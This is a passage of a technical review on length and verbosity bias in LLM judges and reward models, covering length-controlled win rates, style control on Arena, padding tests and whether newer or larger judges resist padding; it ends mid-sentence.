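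### Matching lengths instead of correcting for them

Hu and colleagues propose avoiding the regression. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, they had GPT-4 write reference answers to AlpacaEval's instructions in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band, so neither answer can win by being much longer. The win rate then comes directly from the judge's verdicts.

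They tested both approaches against the judgments of 25 tech industry workers. The workers and the GPT-4 judge compared three sets of GPT-4's answers, first with the usual AlpacaEval references and then with references of matched length. One set, the "enhanced" answers, came from the prompt that asks for rich detail, relevance and logic.

| Answers | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
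|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare length-controlled win rates with people's choices under the usual references, find gaps of 24, 7 and 17 points, and conclude that length control is unreliable. That comparison is a little unfair, because the people were comparing answers of different lengths, while a length-controlled rate is supposed to estimate the result if the lengths were equal. People's choices with matched references are a better target, and against those the gaps shrink to about 6, 2 and 10 points.

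Length-controlled win rates can still differ from people's preferences between answers of matched length. When length was matched, people preferred the enhanced answers 59% of the time, but the length-controlled rate was slightly below 50%, as if the prompt had only added words. The gap was larger for concise answers from other models. People chose Llama 3 70B's concise answers over a length-matched reference 7% of the time and Qwen1.5 72B's 9% of the time, while the length-controlled rates were 26% and 31%. These answers were both short and not very good, and the correction compensated for both.

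The correction can also fail on very long answers. Hu and colleagues computed raw and controlled rates for GPT-4's own answers in each of the five bands. As the average length increased from 146 to 708 words, the raw rate rose from 21% to 71%, while the controlled rate rose only from 44% to 54%. At 913 words the raw rate fell slightly to 67%, but the controlled rate fell to 36%, lower than for the shortest answers. The baseline's answers average 364 words, so hardly any of these pairs can have been close to equal in length. The controlled rate probably fell because the regression estimated the win rate at equal length from data that contained almost no such cases.

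AdapAlpaca's references may be too easy to beat, because a GPT-4 answer written to fill 900 words may be worse than the one GPT-4 would naturally give. They also have to be rewritten whenever the baseline changes. But AdapAlpaca does allow a fair comparison of a model before and after training. Hu and colleagues used it to test Tülu 2 before and after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the average answer grew from 184 words to 267, and the win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. For the 7-billion version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2. Matching for length therefore removed about a sixth of the larger model's gain and a third of the smaller model's.

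A simpler way to match lengths is to keep only the pairs of answers that are already similar in length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this for medical language models on 516 questions, keeping pairs whose lengths were within 20% of each other. With Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, its main model beat MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, in 52.8% of all comparisons and 48.1% of the length-matched ones. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, the change was smaller, from 58.8% to 56.9%. But in some of its other comparisons, only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length, which is too few to conclude much from. Pairs of similar length may also be an unusual sample, for example if they come mainly from questions with short factual answers.

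### A new judge needs a new coefficient

AlpacaEval's $\phi$ describes how GPT-4 Turbo responded to the length of particular models' answers, so it doesn't carry over to other judges. Suppose a newer judge compares the same two models from the worked example and gives the same model term of 0.2, but is less swayed by length, so that the length term is 0.1 instead of 0.38. The raw win rate is now logistic(0.3), or 57%. Subtracting the old judge's 0.38 gives logistic(−0.08), or 48%, and the better model appears to lose. A fresh fit to the new judge's preferences gives 55% again.

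*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) correctly fits AlpacaEval's three-part regression to its own judge's labels. Even changing the question put to the judge can change the scale of the scores. *JudgeArena* (2026), a tool that runs AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with a choice of judges, asks for two numerical scores instead of using the benchmarks' original formats, and warns that the results aren't comparable with the published leaderboards.

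Some conclusions do hold when the judge changes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B on AlpacaEval under all three of its judges. Next-80B's longer answers made length bias an obvious possible explanation, but the model still won after length control.

Each judge gets its own length coefficient $\phi$, which is a rough measure of how sensitive the judge is to length. If two judges see the same answers and one has a much smaller $\phi$, length explains less of its verdicts. But the fair judge in the calculation above had a coefficient of $k\beta$, which comes entirely from quality, and $k$ grows as a judge becomes more consistent. If the noise in a judge's verdicts halves, all its coefficients roughly double, including the one for length, even if it weighs length against quality exactly as before. A more capable judge could therefore have a larger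 length coefficient without being more biased.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) handles the scale problem by dividing each judge's coefficients by their average size. It fitted the verdicts of 19 judges to 87 attributes of the answers, and the correctness of the final answer and the quality of the strategy had much larger weights than most. It cautions that the penalty on large coefficients and correlations between attributes both affect the weights. The Caution about correlations applies to length, which is correlated with many other things.

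Researchers who use length control with newer LLM judges tend to report the corrected scores but not the length coefficient, which makes it hard to compare generations of judges. *MeditronFO* reports a similar measure. For three of its models, the correlation between Gemma-4-31B's preference and the log of the length ratio was 0.14 to 0.16, so longer answers still did somewhat better with a 2026 judge in those comparisons. The correlations don't control for answer quality.

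### Adding terms for formatting

The clearest series of refitted coefficients comes from human votes. Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression in which each model has a strength and the difference between two strengths sets the odds of a win. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four measures of style: the length of the answer and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each enters as

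$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B},$$

rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the values for the two answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens matter when one answer has 20 and the other 40, and hardly at all when they have 500 and 520.

Style control changed the ranking considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to 10th. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues refitted the coefficients with extra terms for emojis and tone (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). The most recent values come from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study in which AI agents trained ten chat models and people at a conference and online then compared them in two rounds.

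| Human votes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, August 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Arena, April 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| RSI Arena, first round, 2026 | 0.169 | 0.294 | −0.007 | 0.223 |
| RSI Arena, second round, 2026 | 0.394 | 0.222 | 0.117 | −0.007 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that when two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. The effect on a single vote is modest, but it accumulates for a model whose answers are always longer.

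RSI Arena's figures are imprecise because they rest on only 795 and 1,096 votes. The 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.04 to 0.37, so the true effect could easily be the same as Arena's. The difference in the effect of lists is harder to attribute to chance, because both intervals for lists lie entirely above Arena's values. The two arenas had different voters and models, and the voters rewarded different features, which is a good reason not to reuse coefficients from another arena.

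Each coefficient also depends on which other terms are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 because it included part of the effect of length. Presumably, a regression with only a length term also attributes to length the effects of other features that long answers share, and each added style term removes some of those effects from the length coefficient. Adding style terms doesn't separate length from quality, though. LMSYS says its analysis is observational and can't do this, and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better.

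Huang and colleagues report that in the first round, NVIDIA's own version of the model they used led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 without style control, but only by 1,095 to 1,094 with it. Nearly all of the lead therefore came from style, or from merits that go with style. Between the rounds, DeepSeek's agent retrained its model, and the median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even with length and formatting controlled, its deficit to NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35. Answers of 61 tokens were probably too short for many questions, and the correction left much of the benefit of answering more fully in the rating. It may also have left in some of the preference for length itself, if one coefficient is a poor fit for such an extreme change.

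By late 2026 this kind of control is standard on leaderboards that use human votes. Huang and colleagues report that it has been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. The exception is web search, where Arena returned to a plain Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 after noticing that style affects votes differently there (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). In May 2026 Arena added terms for two more biases in votes from a new source, one of them a preference for the answer on the left.

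For LLM judges, the nearest equivalent is Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues added length and formatting terms to its Bradley–Terry fit and found that length had the most influence. Arena-Hard's second version includes a length term, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used to check whether a new training method had improved results only by producing longer answers. The method still outperformed two competing methods after the correction. The same kind of regression can also measure the influence of another feature with length held fixed, as *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does.

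### Holding quality fixed with human scores

What all these regressions lack is a separate measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had one. Their main subject was whether judges favour their own answers, but they checked length along the way. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then, as judges, scored all 5,364 answers on six criteria such as completeness and correctness. Three trained people scored each answer on the same criteria. Leaving out the terms for self-preference and a constant for each criterion, their regression with length added is

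$$\text{judge's score} = a_j + b_j \cdot \text{human score} + c_j \tanh(\text{length}) + \text{error},$$

where length is relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Each judge $j$ has its own $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$, so a judge can be more lenient than people, or respond less to quality, without either of these showing up as length bias.

The judges gave higher scores to longer answers, overall and on every criterion, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores. This is an example of the fair judge's coefficient $k\beta$ in real data, because the raw scores showed a clear preference for length and people shared nearly all of it. The result is stronger than it may look, because human scores are a noisy measure of quality. The length term would normally pick up some of the real quality they miss, making $c_j$ too large.

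Like *DeepRepoQA*'s subtraction of human scores, though, this method can't detect a preference for length that people and judges share, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues list such shared preferences among their assumptions. The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for any bias to show, and each judge scored answers one at a time, so it never saw a shorter answer beside a longer one. In Hou and colleagues' study of scientific answers, two of the four judges showed a preference for extra length, while the experts showed none. All nine judges in *Play Favorites* date from 2023 and 2024 and range from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

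## Do larger and more accurate judges resist padding better?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found the first evidence that larger and more accurate judges might resist padding better. For their "repetitive list" attack, they took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a version of its list that GPT-4 had rephrased, as in the molecular biology answer described earlier. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

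Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical, so an inability to call ties doesn't explain the failures. GPT-4 also wrote the padding, so any preference for its own text would have made it fail more often.

With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be from about 2% to 27%. The range for the other two starts at about 73%, so the difference is real. But GPT-4 was also newer than GPT-3.5 and trained differently.

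By contrast, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* that length affects larger models more strongly. They had 16 models judge one another's answers to 50 questions. The three judges with more than 100 billion parameters chose the longer answer 62% of the time on average, while the six with fewer than 10 billion chose it about 53% of the time.

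That conclusion doesn't follow, because the answers differed in quality. A small judge that guesses will look unbiased on this measure, and a better judge will look biased if the longer answers tend to be better. Koo and colleagues argue that quality was nearly equal, but their evidence is an automatic score of similarity to a reference answer, which is a crude measure of quality. In their breakdown, GPT-4 chose the longer answer 71% of the time for answers from large models and 46% for answers from small ones. They call such differences small, but the differences look more like a judge responding to quality.

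### The same padding for eight judges

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* avoids this problem by adding one fixed string of innocuous padding. It tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. The pairs came from LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. The verbosity bias score was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

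This drop is large, but it is between one company's smallest model and another company's flagship. The paper gives no verbosity scores for the three larger Qwen3 models, which would show whether size helps.

The smallest Qwen3 was also a poor judge. Its accuracy on LLMBar was 46%, with an interval that includes the 50% expected from guessing, and it reversed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. A judge that is mostly guessing will change many verdicts whatever is added to the prompt. Since the paper gives no formula for its verbosity score, readers can't calculate how much of the 0.547 comes from guessing.

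Accuracy did not rise steadily with size either. On LLMBar, Qwen3 scored 46% at 1.7 billion parameters, 62% at 4 billion and 68% at 32 billion. On PandaLM, another set of comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%. In 18 tests between neighbouring sizes or releases, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion was significant after correction for multiple testing, on LLMBar and on votes from Arena. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it.

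The paper reports a correlation of −0.957 between a judge's accuracy on LLMBar and its tendency to reverse its verdict when the answers swap places, which is a different bias from sensitivity to padding. It describes this as an association on one dataset and one panel of models. For padding, it is safe to conclude only that a judge with near-chance accuracy does much worse than a good one.

### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

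Zhou and colleagues tested more judges and published each one's accuracy alongside its sensitivity to length. They took pairs of answers from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of human preferences, and told Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the better answer in each pair more concise and the worse one longer, while changing as little else as possible. After the filtering described earlier, 291 pairs remained. Two doctoral students checked 16 of them and found that the rewrite had worked as intended in 15 and that the better answer was still better in all 16.

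Here are the results for the general-purpose judges. The last column is an upper limit on what chance alone could produce.

| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Bias sensitivity rate for length (%) | Most that chance could cause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3 | 66.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 36.2 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5 | 41.2 | 27.5 |
| o4-mini | 89.0 | 30.5 | 11.0 |
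| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9 | 22.5 | 13.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.9 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7 | 11.2 | 11.3 |

The limit comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a judge is right about a given pair with probability $p$ each time it sees the pair, and that the rewrite makes no difference. The share of its right verdicts that turn wrong on the second look is then

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[p]} = 1 - \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} \le 1 - E[p],$$

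where $E$ is the average over all pairs. The right-hand side is just the judge's error rate on the original pairs. Real judges repeat many of their mistakes, so chance usually causes less than this.

GPT-3.5's 66% is far above its limit, so the rewriting clearly changed its verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 are at or below theirs, so these figures don't establish length bias in either model. The difference between weak and strong judges therefore partly reflects how much they guess.

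Guessing can't explain o4-mini's sensitivity to length. The model was as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original pairs but nearly three times as sensitive to length, and at least 19 of its 30.5 points must come from the rewrite. Reasoning before the verdict doesn't explain the difference either, since o4-mini reasons first and Kimi K2, which did much better, does not.

The two small Qwen models are another exception. Qwen3-8B is newer and slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, yet its sensitivity to length was 5 points higher. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign of improvement. Across all 12 biases together, Qwen3-8B was less sensitive than Qwen2.5-7B (22.2% versus 26.9%), so the overall improvement came from other biases.

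Zhou and colleagues also tested four models fine-tuned specifically to judge. Auto-J-13B was about as accurate as Qwen3-8B and had the highest length sensitivity of all 18 judges, at 73.8%. Length sensitivity was 51.2% for Prometheus-7B and 59.1% for JudgeLM-7B, though JudgeLM's accuracy of 53% suggests that it was close to guessing. Selene-1-Mini, with 8 billion parameters, had a length sensitivity of 23.9%, lower than o4-mini's. Fine-tuning a model to judge evidently doesn't have to make it prefer long answers, but three of the four fine-tuned judges did badly on this test.

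The most informative comparison is between reward models, because all seven in the study have 8 billion parameters. Two of them start from the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and were almost equally accurate on the original pairs:

| Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy (%) | Bias sensitivity rate for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, version 2 | 84.2 | 15.5 |
| Allen Institute for AI (Instruct version) | 84.5 | 38.2 |

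One model was about two and a half times as sensitive as the other, even though their size, starting point and accuracy were nearly the same. An older Skywork model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, was at 22.2%. Zhou and colleagues credit the larger and more carefully filtered preference data behind Skywork's second version. That explanation is plausible, but the training procedures also differed.

Across all 18 judges, the correlation between accuracy and length sensitivity is −0.74, based on the published figures. Among the 11 judges with accuracy above 80%, it is only −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few judges. Most of the overall relationship comes from the difference between poor judges and decent ones. An accuracy of 85% is little help in predicting whether a judge's length sensitivity is nearer 12% or 38%.

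### One training set, several sizes

The best test of the effect of model size is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million preference pairs and scored them on a benchmark that varies the style of the answers.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses about 1,300 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headers and lists. In the "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer does. The difference in length is very large for general-knowledge questions, where a concise answer has about 40 tokens and an elaborate one has 350 to 490. A judge that ignored style would be equally accurate on easy and hard comparisons.

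A smaller gap could mean that a judge gives less weight to style, or that it has become better at spotting the wrong answer, so that the same preference for style changes fewer verdicts. A simple model can separate the two. Suppose the judge's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one is a quality term $m$, plus or minus a style term $b$, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

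$$\text{easy accuracy} = \Phi(m+b), \qquad \text{hard accuracy} = \Phi(m-b),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for $m$ and $b$ with the published accuracies gives the last two columns here.

| Starting model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap | Quality term $m$ | Style term $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 54.8 | 35.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
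| Qwen3 4B | 92.1 | 67.9 | 24.2 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 70.1 | 21.8 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.3 | 57.8 | 33.5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 67.8 | 23.7 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 1.49 | 0.39 |

The gap shrinks with size in both families. The style term also falls, by about a quarter from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest and by a third across the Llama models. Less noise in a larger model would by itself raise both $b$ and AlpacaEval's length coefficient, so the fall looks like a real decline in the weight on style.

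But getting better at judging quality narrows the gap at least as much. The gap drops from 23.7 points for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 10.5 for the one with 8 billion. If the style term had stayed at 0.46 and only the quality term had risen, the gap would still have dropped to about 12. The larger model gets far more of the hard comparisons right mainly because it is better at recognising the wrong answer, and only slightly because style affects its scores less.

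The calculation is rough because it treats four very different kinds of question as one, but it predicts the models' accuracy on pairs of equal style to within 3 points. A more serious limitation is that *RM-Bench* combines length with formatting, and its detailed answers contain more information than its concise ones. The results show that increasing model size reduces the bias toward long, elaborate answers, which aren't quite the same as padded ones.

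Size helps much less without good data. On the same benchmark, NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.2% on easy comparisons and 47.8% on hard ones, and its 340-billion-parameter model scored 81.0% and 56.1%. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model outperformed both by 30 points or more on the hard comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* then took further pairs whose original labels had failed its filters, swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in them, and added them to the training data. With these pairs, the gap between the same 8-billion-parameter model's easy and hard scores fell from 10.5 points to 4.1.

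### When the right answer is the padded one

*One Bias After Another* tested two of the same Skywork models in a different experiment and found no benefit from size. For each grade-school maths question, a small Llama model wrote a right and a wrong answer of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then expanded the right answer to about 477 words. This expansion shouldn't affect how often a reward model prefers the right answer.

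| Reward model | Right answer concise (%) | Right answer expanded (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |

DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model, was at chance when the answers were equally long and did much better when the correct answer was longer. The newer models did worse when the correct answer was longer. The larger Qwen3 model was more accurate than the smaller one, but its accuracy fell about as much when the extra text was added.

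The paper's fix is evidence against the idea that the expanded answers deserved their lower scores because the small Llama model introduced mistakes as it expanded them. The fix finds a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates long right answers from short ones, and removes that direction. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on expanded answers then rose from 71.0% to 81.4%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. If mistakes had caused the drop, removing information about length shouldn't have reversed most of it.

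*One Bias After Another* suggests that developers overcorrected when they curated data to remove the preference for length, but that can't fully explain the results for the Allen Institute's model. The model looks biased towards long answers in Zhou and colleagues' test, where the worse answer was longer and it was the reward model most easily moved towards length. Yet it looks biased against long answers in *One Bias After Another*, where it lost the most accuracy when the better answer was longer.

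The difference may come from the test material. Zhou and colleagues used everyday requests, where a fuller answer is often better, and their rewrite also shortened the better answer and may have removed something useful. Almost 500 words on a grade-school sum, by contrast, is excessive. A reward model could easily have learned to prefer detail up to a point and penalise it beyond that, in which case a single bias score would depend on which side of that point the test falls.

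### Testing size alone

Testing whether size affects length bias requires comparing judges from the same model family, because families can differ even in the direction of their bias, and those differences could obscure the effect of size. On the 50 expanded answers in *Judging the Judges*, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama all preferred the longer version, with signed preferences between +0.24 and +0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version.

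Zhou and colleagues compared judges of different sizes within one family. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to resist the 12 biases, and found that sensitivity fell with size among judges that write out a verdict but stayed low at every size among reward models. However, the result pools all the biases, and ordinary judges haven't had this training.

Researchers also have to measure, at each model size, how often a judge contradicts itself on the same prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) did this while studying how the wording of a prompt changes the verdicts of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It left out any result where a judge's agreement with itself on repeated prompts was below 0.90, which excluded more results from the smaller models. Among the remaining results, stability across wordings did not improve steadily with size, and on one of the four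 tasks the largest model was less stable than the middle one.

A similar study of padding would pad the better and worse answers separately, add several different amounts of text, and compare judges of different sizes on pairs that all of them judge correctly without padding. It would also need a measure that varies enough to show differences between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) includes large and small models from the same companies, but the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, too close to zero to rank them.

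The number of pairs also matters because good judges now have low bias sensitivity rates. With Zhou and colleagues' 291 pairs, a rate of 12% has a 95% interval of about 8% to 16%. A test of that size can distinguish Claude 3.7 Sonnet from o4-mini, but would probably miss a drop from 12% to 9% between two sizes of the same model.

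## Are the judges of 2026 less swayed by length than those of 2023 and 2024?

In the most direct comparison, judges from 2026 hardly ever reward repetitive padding, but neither did the better of two judges from 2024. The 2026 judges also often mark a good answer down for being padded.

In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* ran CALM's tests on two judges from the original 2024 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five models from 2026. CALM's released data always puts the better answer first, which would make GPT-3.5 Turbo look more accurate than it is, because it strongly tends to pick whichever answer comes first. The new study shuffled the order, so rerunning the old judges was worthwhile.

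The padding test used CALM's 500 pairs of a clear and a muddled answer. Every judge compared each pair without padding, then with the muddled answer padded, then with the clear one padded. Judges had to explain their choice briefly and pick one answer, with no ties allowed. The table's first three columns of figures show how often each judge picked the clear answer. The last two show the excess change, in verdicts per 100.

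| Judge | No padding (%) | Worse answer padded (%) | Better answer padded (%) | Excess, worse padded | Excess, better padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 | 72 | 95 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 97 | 95 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 98 | 75 | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 98 | 85 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 97 | 85 | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 98 | 87 | 0 | 10 |
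| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98 | 99 | 81 | 1 | 17 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favors padded answers. Its accuracy falls by 14 points when the worse answer is padded and rises by 9 when the better one is. The five judges from 2026 penalize padding. They become slightly more accurate when the worse answer is padded and lose 10 to 19 points when the better one is. GPT-4o becomes slightly less accurate in both cases, so it has no clear preference for or against padding.

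Averaging the two tests gives a rough measure of whether padding helps or hurts an answer. Padding raised an answer's share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts by 11 points. It lowered that share by 1 point with GPT-4o, and by between 5.5 points (Qwen3.8-27B) and 11.5 points (GPT-6.1 Sol) with the 2026 judges. On this measure, GPT-4o was the least swayed of the seven judges, and GPT-6.1 Sol was swayed against padded answers about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo was swayed towards them.

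Whether judges have improved since 2024 depends on which 2024 judge is the baseline. The choice of baseline matters for 2023 too. GPT-4 already resisted the repetitive lists that fooled GPT-3.5 in Zheng and colleagues' test, so strong judges had mostly stopped rewarding plain repetition by the time people began to measure it.

CALM's released data pads only the worse answer, so it can't reveal the new penalty on padding, but researchers still use it. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, used it to test six recent judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemma 4 model, and reported average robustness rates of 0.74 to 0.88 across nine biases. A judge that penalises padding would keep nearly all its verdicts in the length part of that test, which would raise its average.

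### Is the penalty for padding a bias?

The better answer in these pairs is better mainly because it is clearer, so padding it removes part of its advantage. For example, one test question asks for the price of a pen, given the prices of a book and a magazine. The padded version of the clear answer begins "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost", while the other answer reads "you slash that in half, and boom, you got the mag price". The choice is easy before the padding, but afterwards it is between a stuffy answer and a slangy one, and a sensible reader could pick either.

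The 2026 judges tend to change their verdicts on the same pairs, which suggests that some of the changes are reasonable. When padding the better answer changed one judge's verdict, it changed another's 46% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. The padding evidently damaged some answers more than others.

The second is that padding costs the clear answer more than the muddled one. The simple model used earlier for *RM-Bench* can put the two tests on one scale. Let a judge be right with probability $\Phi(m)$ before the padding, and let padding add $b$ to the score of the answer that receives it. Then

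$$\text{worse padded: } \Phi(m-b), \qquad \text{better padded: } \Phi(m+b).$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two tests give nearly the same value, $b = 0.50$ and $b = 0.57$, as a fixed bonus for length would. For the 2026 judges, padding the better answer gives values between −0.7 and −1.2, while padding the worse one gives only −0.1 to −0.5. A judge that simply disliked length should penalize both answers about equally, whereas one that valued clarity would penalize padding more in the answer that was clearer to begin with. The estimates from the worse answer are uncertain, though, because they depend on very few verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rise from 97% to 98%, for example, reflects a change in about five pairs.

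However, GPT-4o, which was right 99% of the time before the padding, lost only 4 points on the same rewrites. Its accuracy should have fallen further if the padding had plainly ruined the clear answers. The newer judges penalize wordiness more, but nobody has asked people to judge the padded pairs, so we can't tell whether the penalty is too harsh.

### What the prompt and the easy pairs could hide

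Every judge in this comparison received CALM's prompt, which tells it not to let length influence the evaluation. Newer models generally follow instructions more closely, which could explain part of the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the rest. Without the instruction, the 2026 judges might give longer answers some credit. The instruction doesn't explain why they penalise padding, however. Either they fail to follow it, or they treat repetition as a fault in the writing rather than a matter of length. The prompt gives them grounds to treat it as a fault, since it also asks about helpfulness and relevance.

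The pairs are also easy, because GPT-4-Turbo often exaggerated the flaws in the worse answers. One, for example, describes a long walk at the zoo as "an elongated duration of ambulation". The 2026 judges picked the better answer in 94% to 98% of pairs before any padding was added, so a slight preference for longer answers might never change a verdict.

Under the same model, if the 2026 judges rewarded padding as strongly as GPT-3.5 Turbo does ($b = 0.5$), padding the worse answer would lower their accuracy to between 85% and 94%, but their accuracy rose. With $b = 0.1$, a judge that starts at 97% would lose less than one point, which 500 pairs could not reliably detect. The test therefore rules out a length bonus as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo's in the new judges, but not a slight one that would matter when two answers are close in quality.

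Two strong models often give answers of similar quality. A length preference too weak to make a judge choose a muddled answer over a better one could still determine which of two similar answers it chooses.

### Correlations close to zero

A much larger study seems to answer the question. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with verdicts from human experts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. They measured length bias as the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict, and no judge scored above 0.011.

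The paper contrasts its correlation of 0.0103 with the "20–40% variance" in the literature of 2023 and infers that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models. The two figures are on different scales, because a correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance. A correlation of 0.0103 corresponds to about 0.01% of the variance, while 20% to 40% of the variance corresponds to correlations of 0.45 to 0.63. Measured as shares of variance, the supposed fall is even larger, roughly two-thousandfold or more, which is hard to believe. The older figures also cover style, and they come from different judges and tasks.

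The correlation hardly falls within the study either. It averages 0.006 for the four judges from 2024 and 0.003 for both the nine from 2025 and the eight from 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B account for most of the difference, while GPT-4o (0.0031) is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 (0.0032). More capable judges don't consistently have lower correlations. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the 21 judges on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise correct answers, and Qwen3 8B ranked 19th, but Qwen3 8B had the lower correlation (0.0011).

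The correlations are all surprisingly small. These judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs that the experts didn't call a tie. If longer answers also tend to be better on MT-Bench, as in most preference data, the preferences of a judge that accurate should show a clear positive correlation with length even if the judge gives length no weight.

One possible explanation is how the study coded its data. Suppose answer A has 300 words, answer B has 100, and the judge always picks the longer one.

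| Order shown | Length of A minus length of B | Judge picks | Verdict coded by answer (A = +1) | Verdict coded by position (first = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +200 | A | +1 | +1 |
| B, then A | +200 | A | +1 | −1 |

If the verdict is coded by answer, this judge has a strong positive correlation. If it is coded by position while the length difference still refers to A and B, the two rows cancel and the correlation is zero, even though the judge chose by length both times. The paper defines the length difference but doesn't state how the verdict was coded when the order was reversed.

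The size of the published values can serve as a check. With matching codes, a judge that ignored length on $N$ pairs would still show a chance correlation with a standard deviation of about

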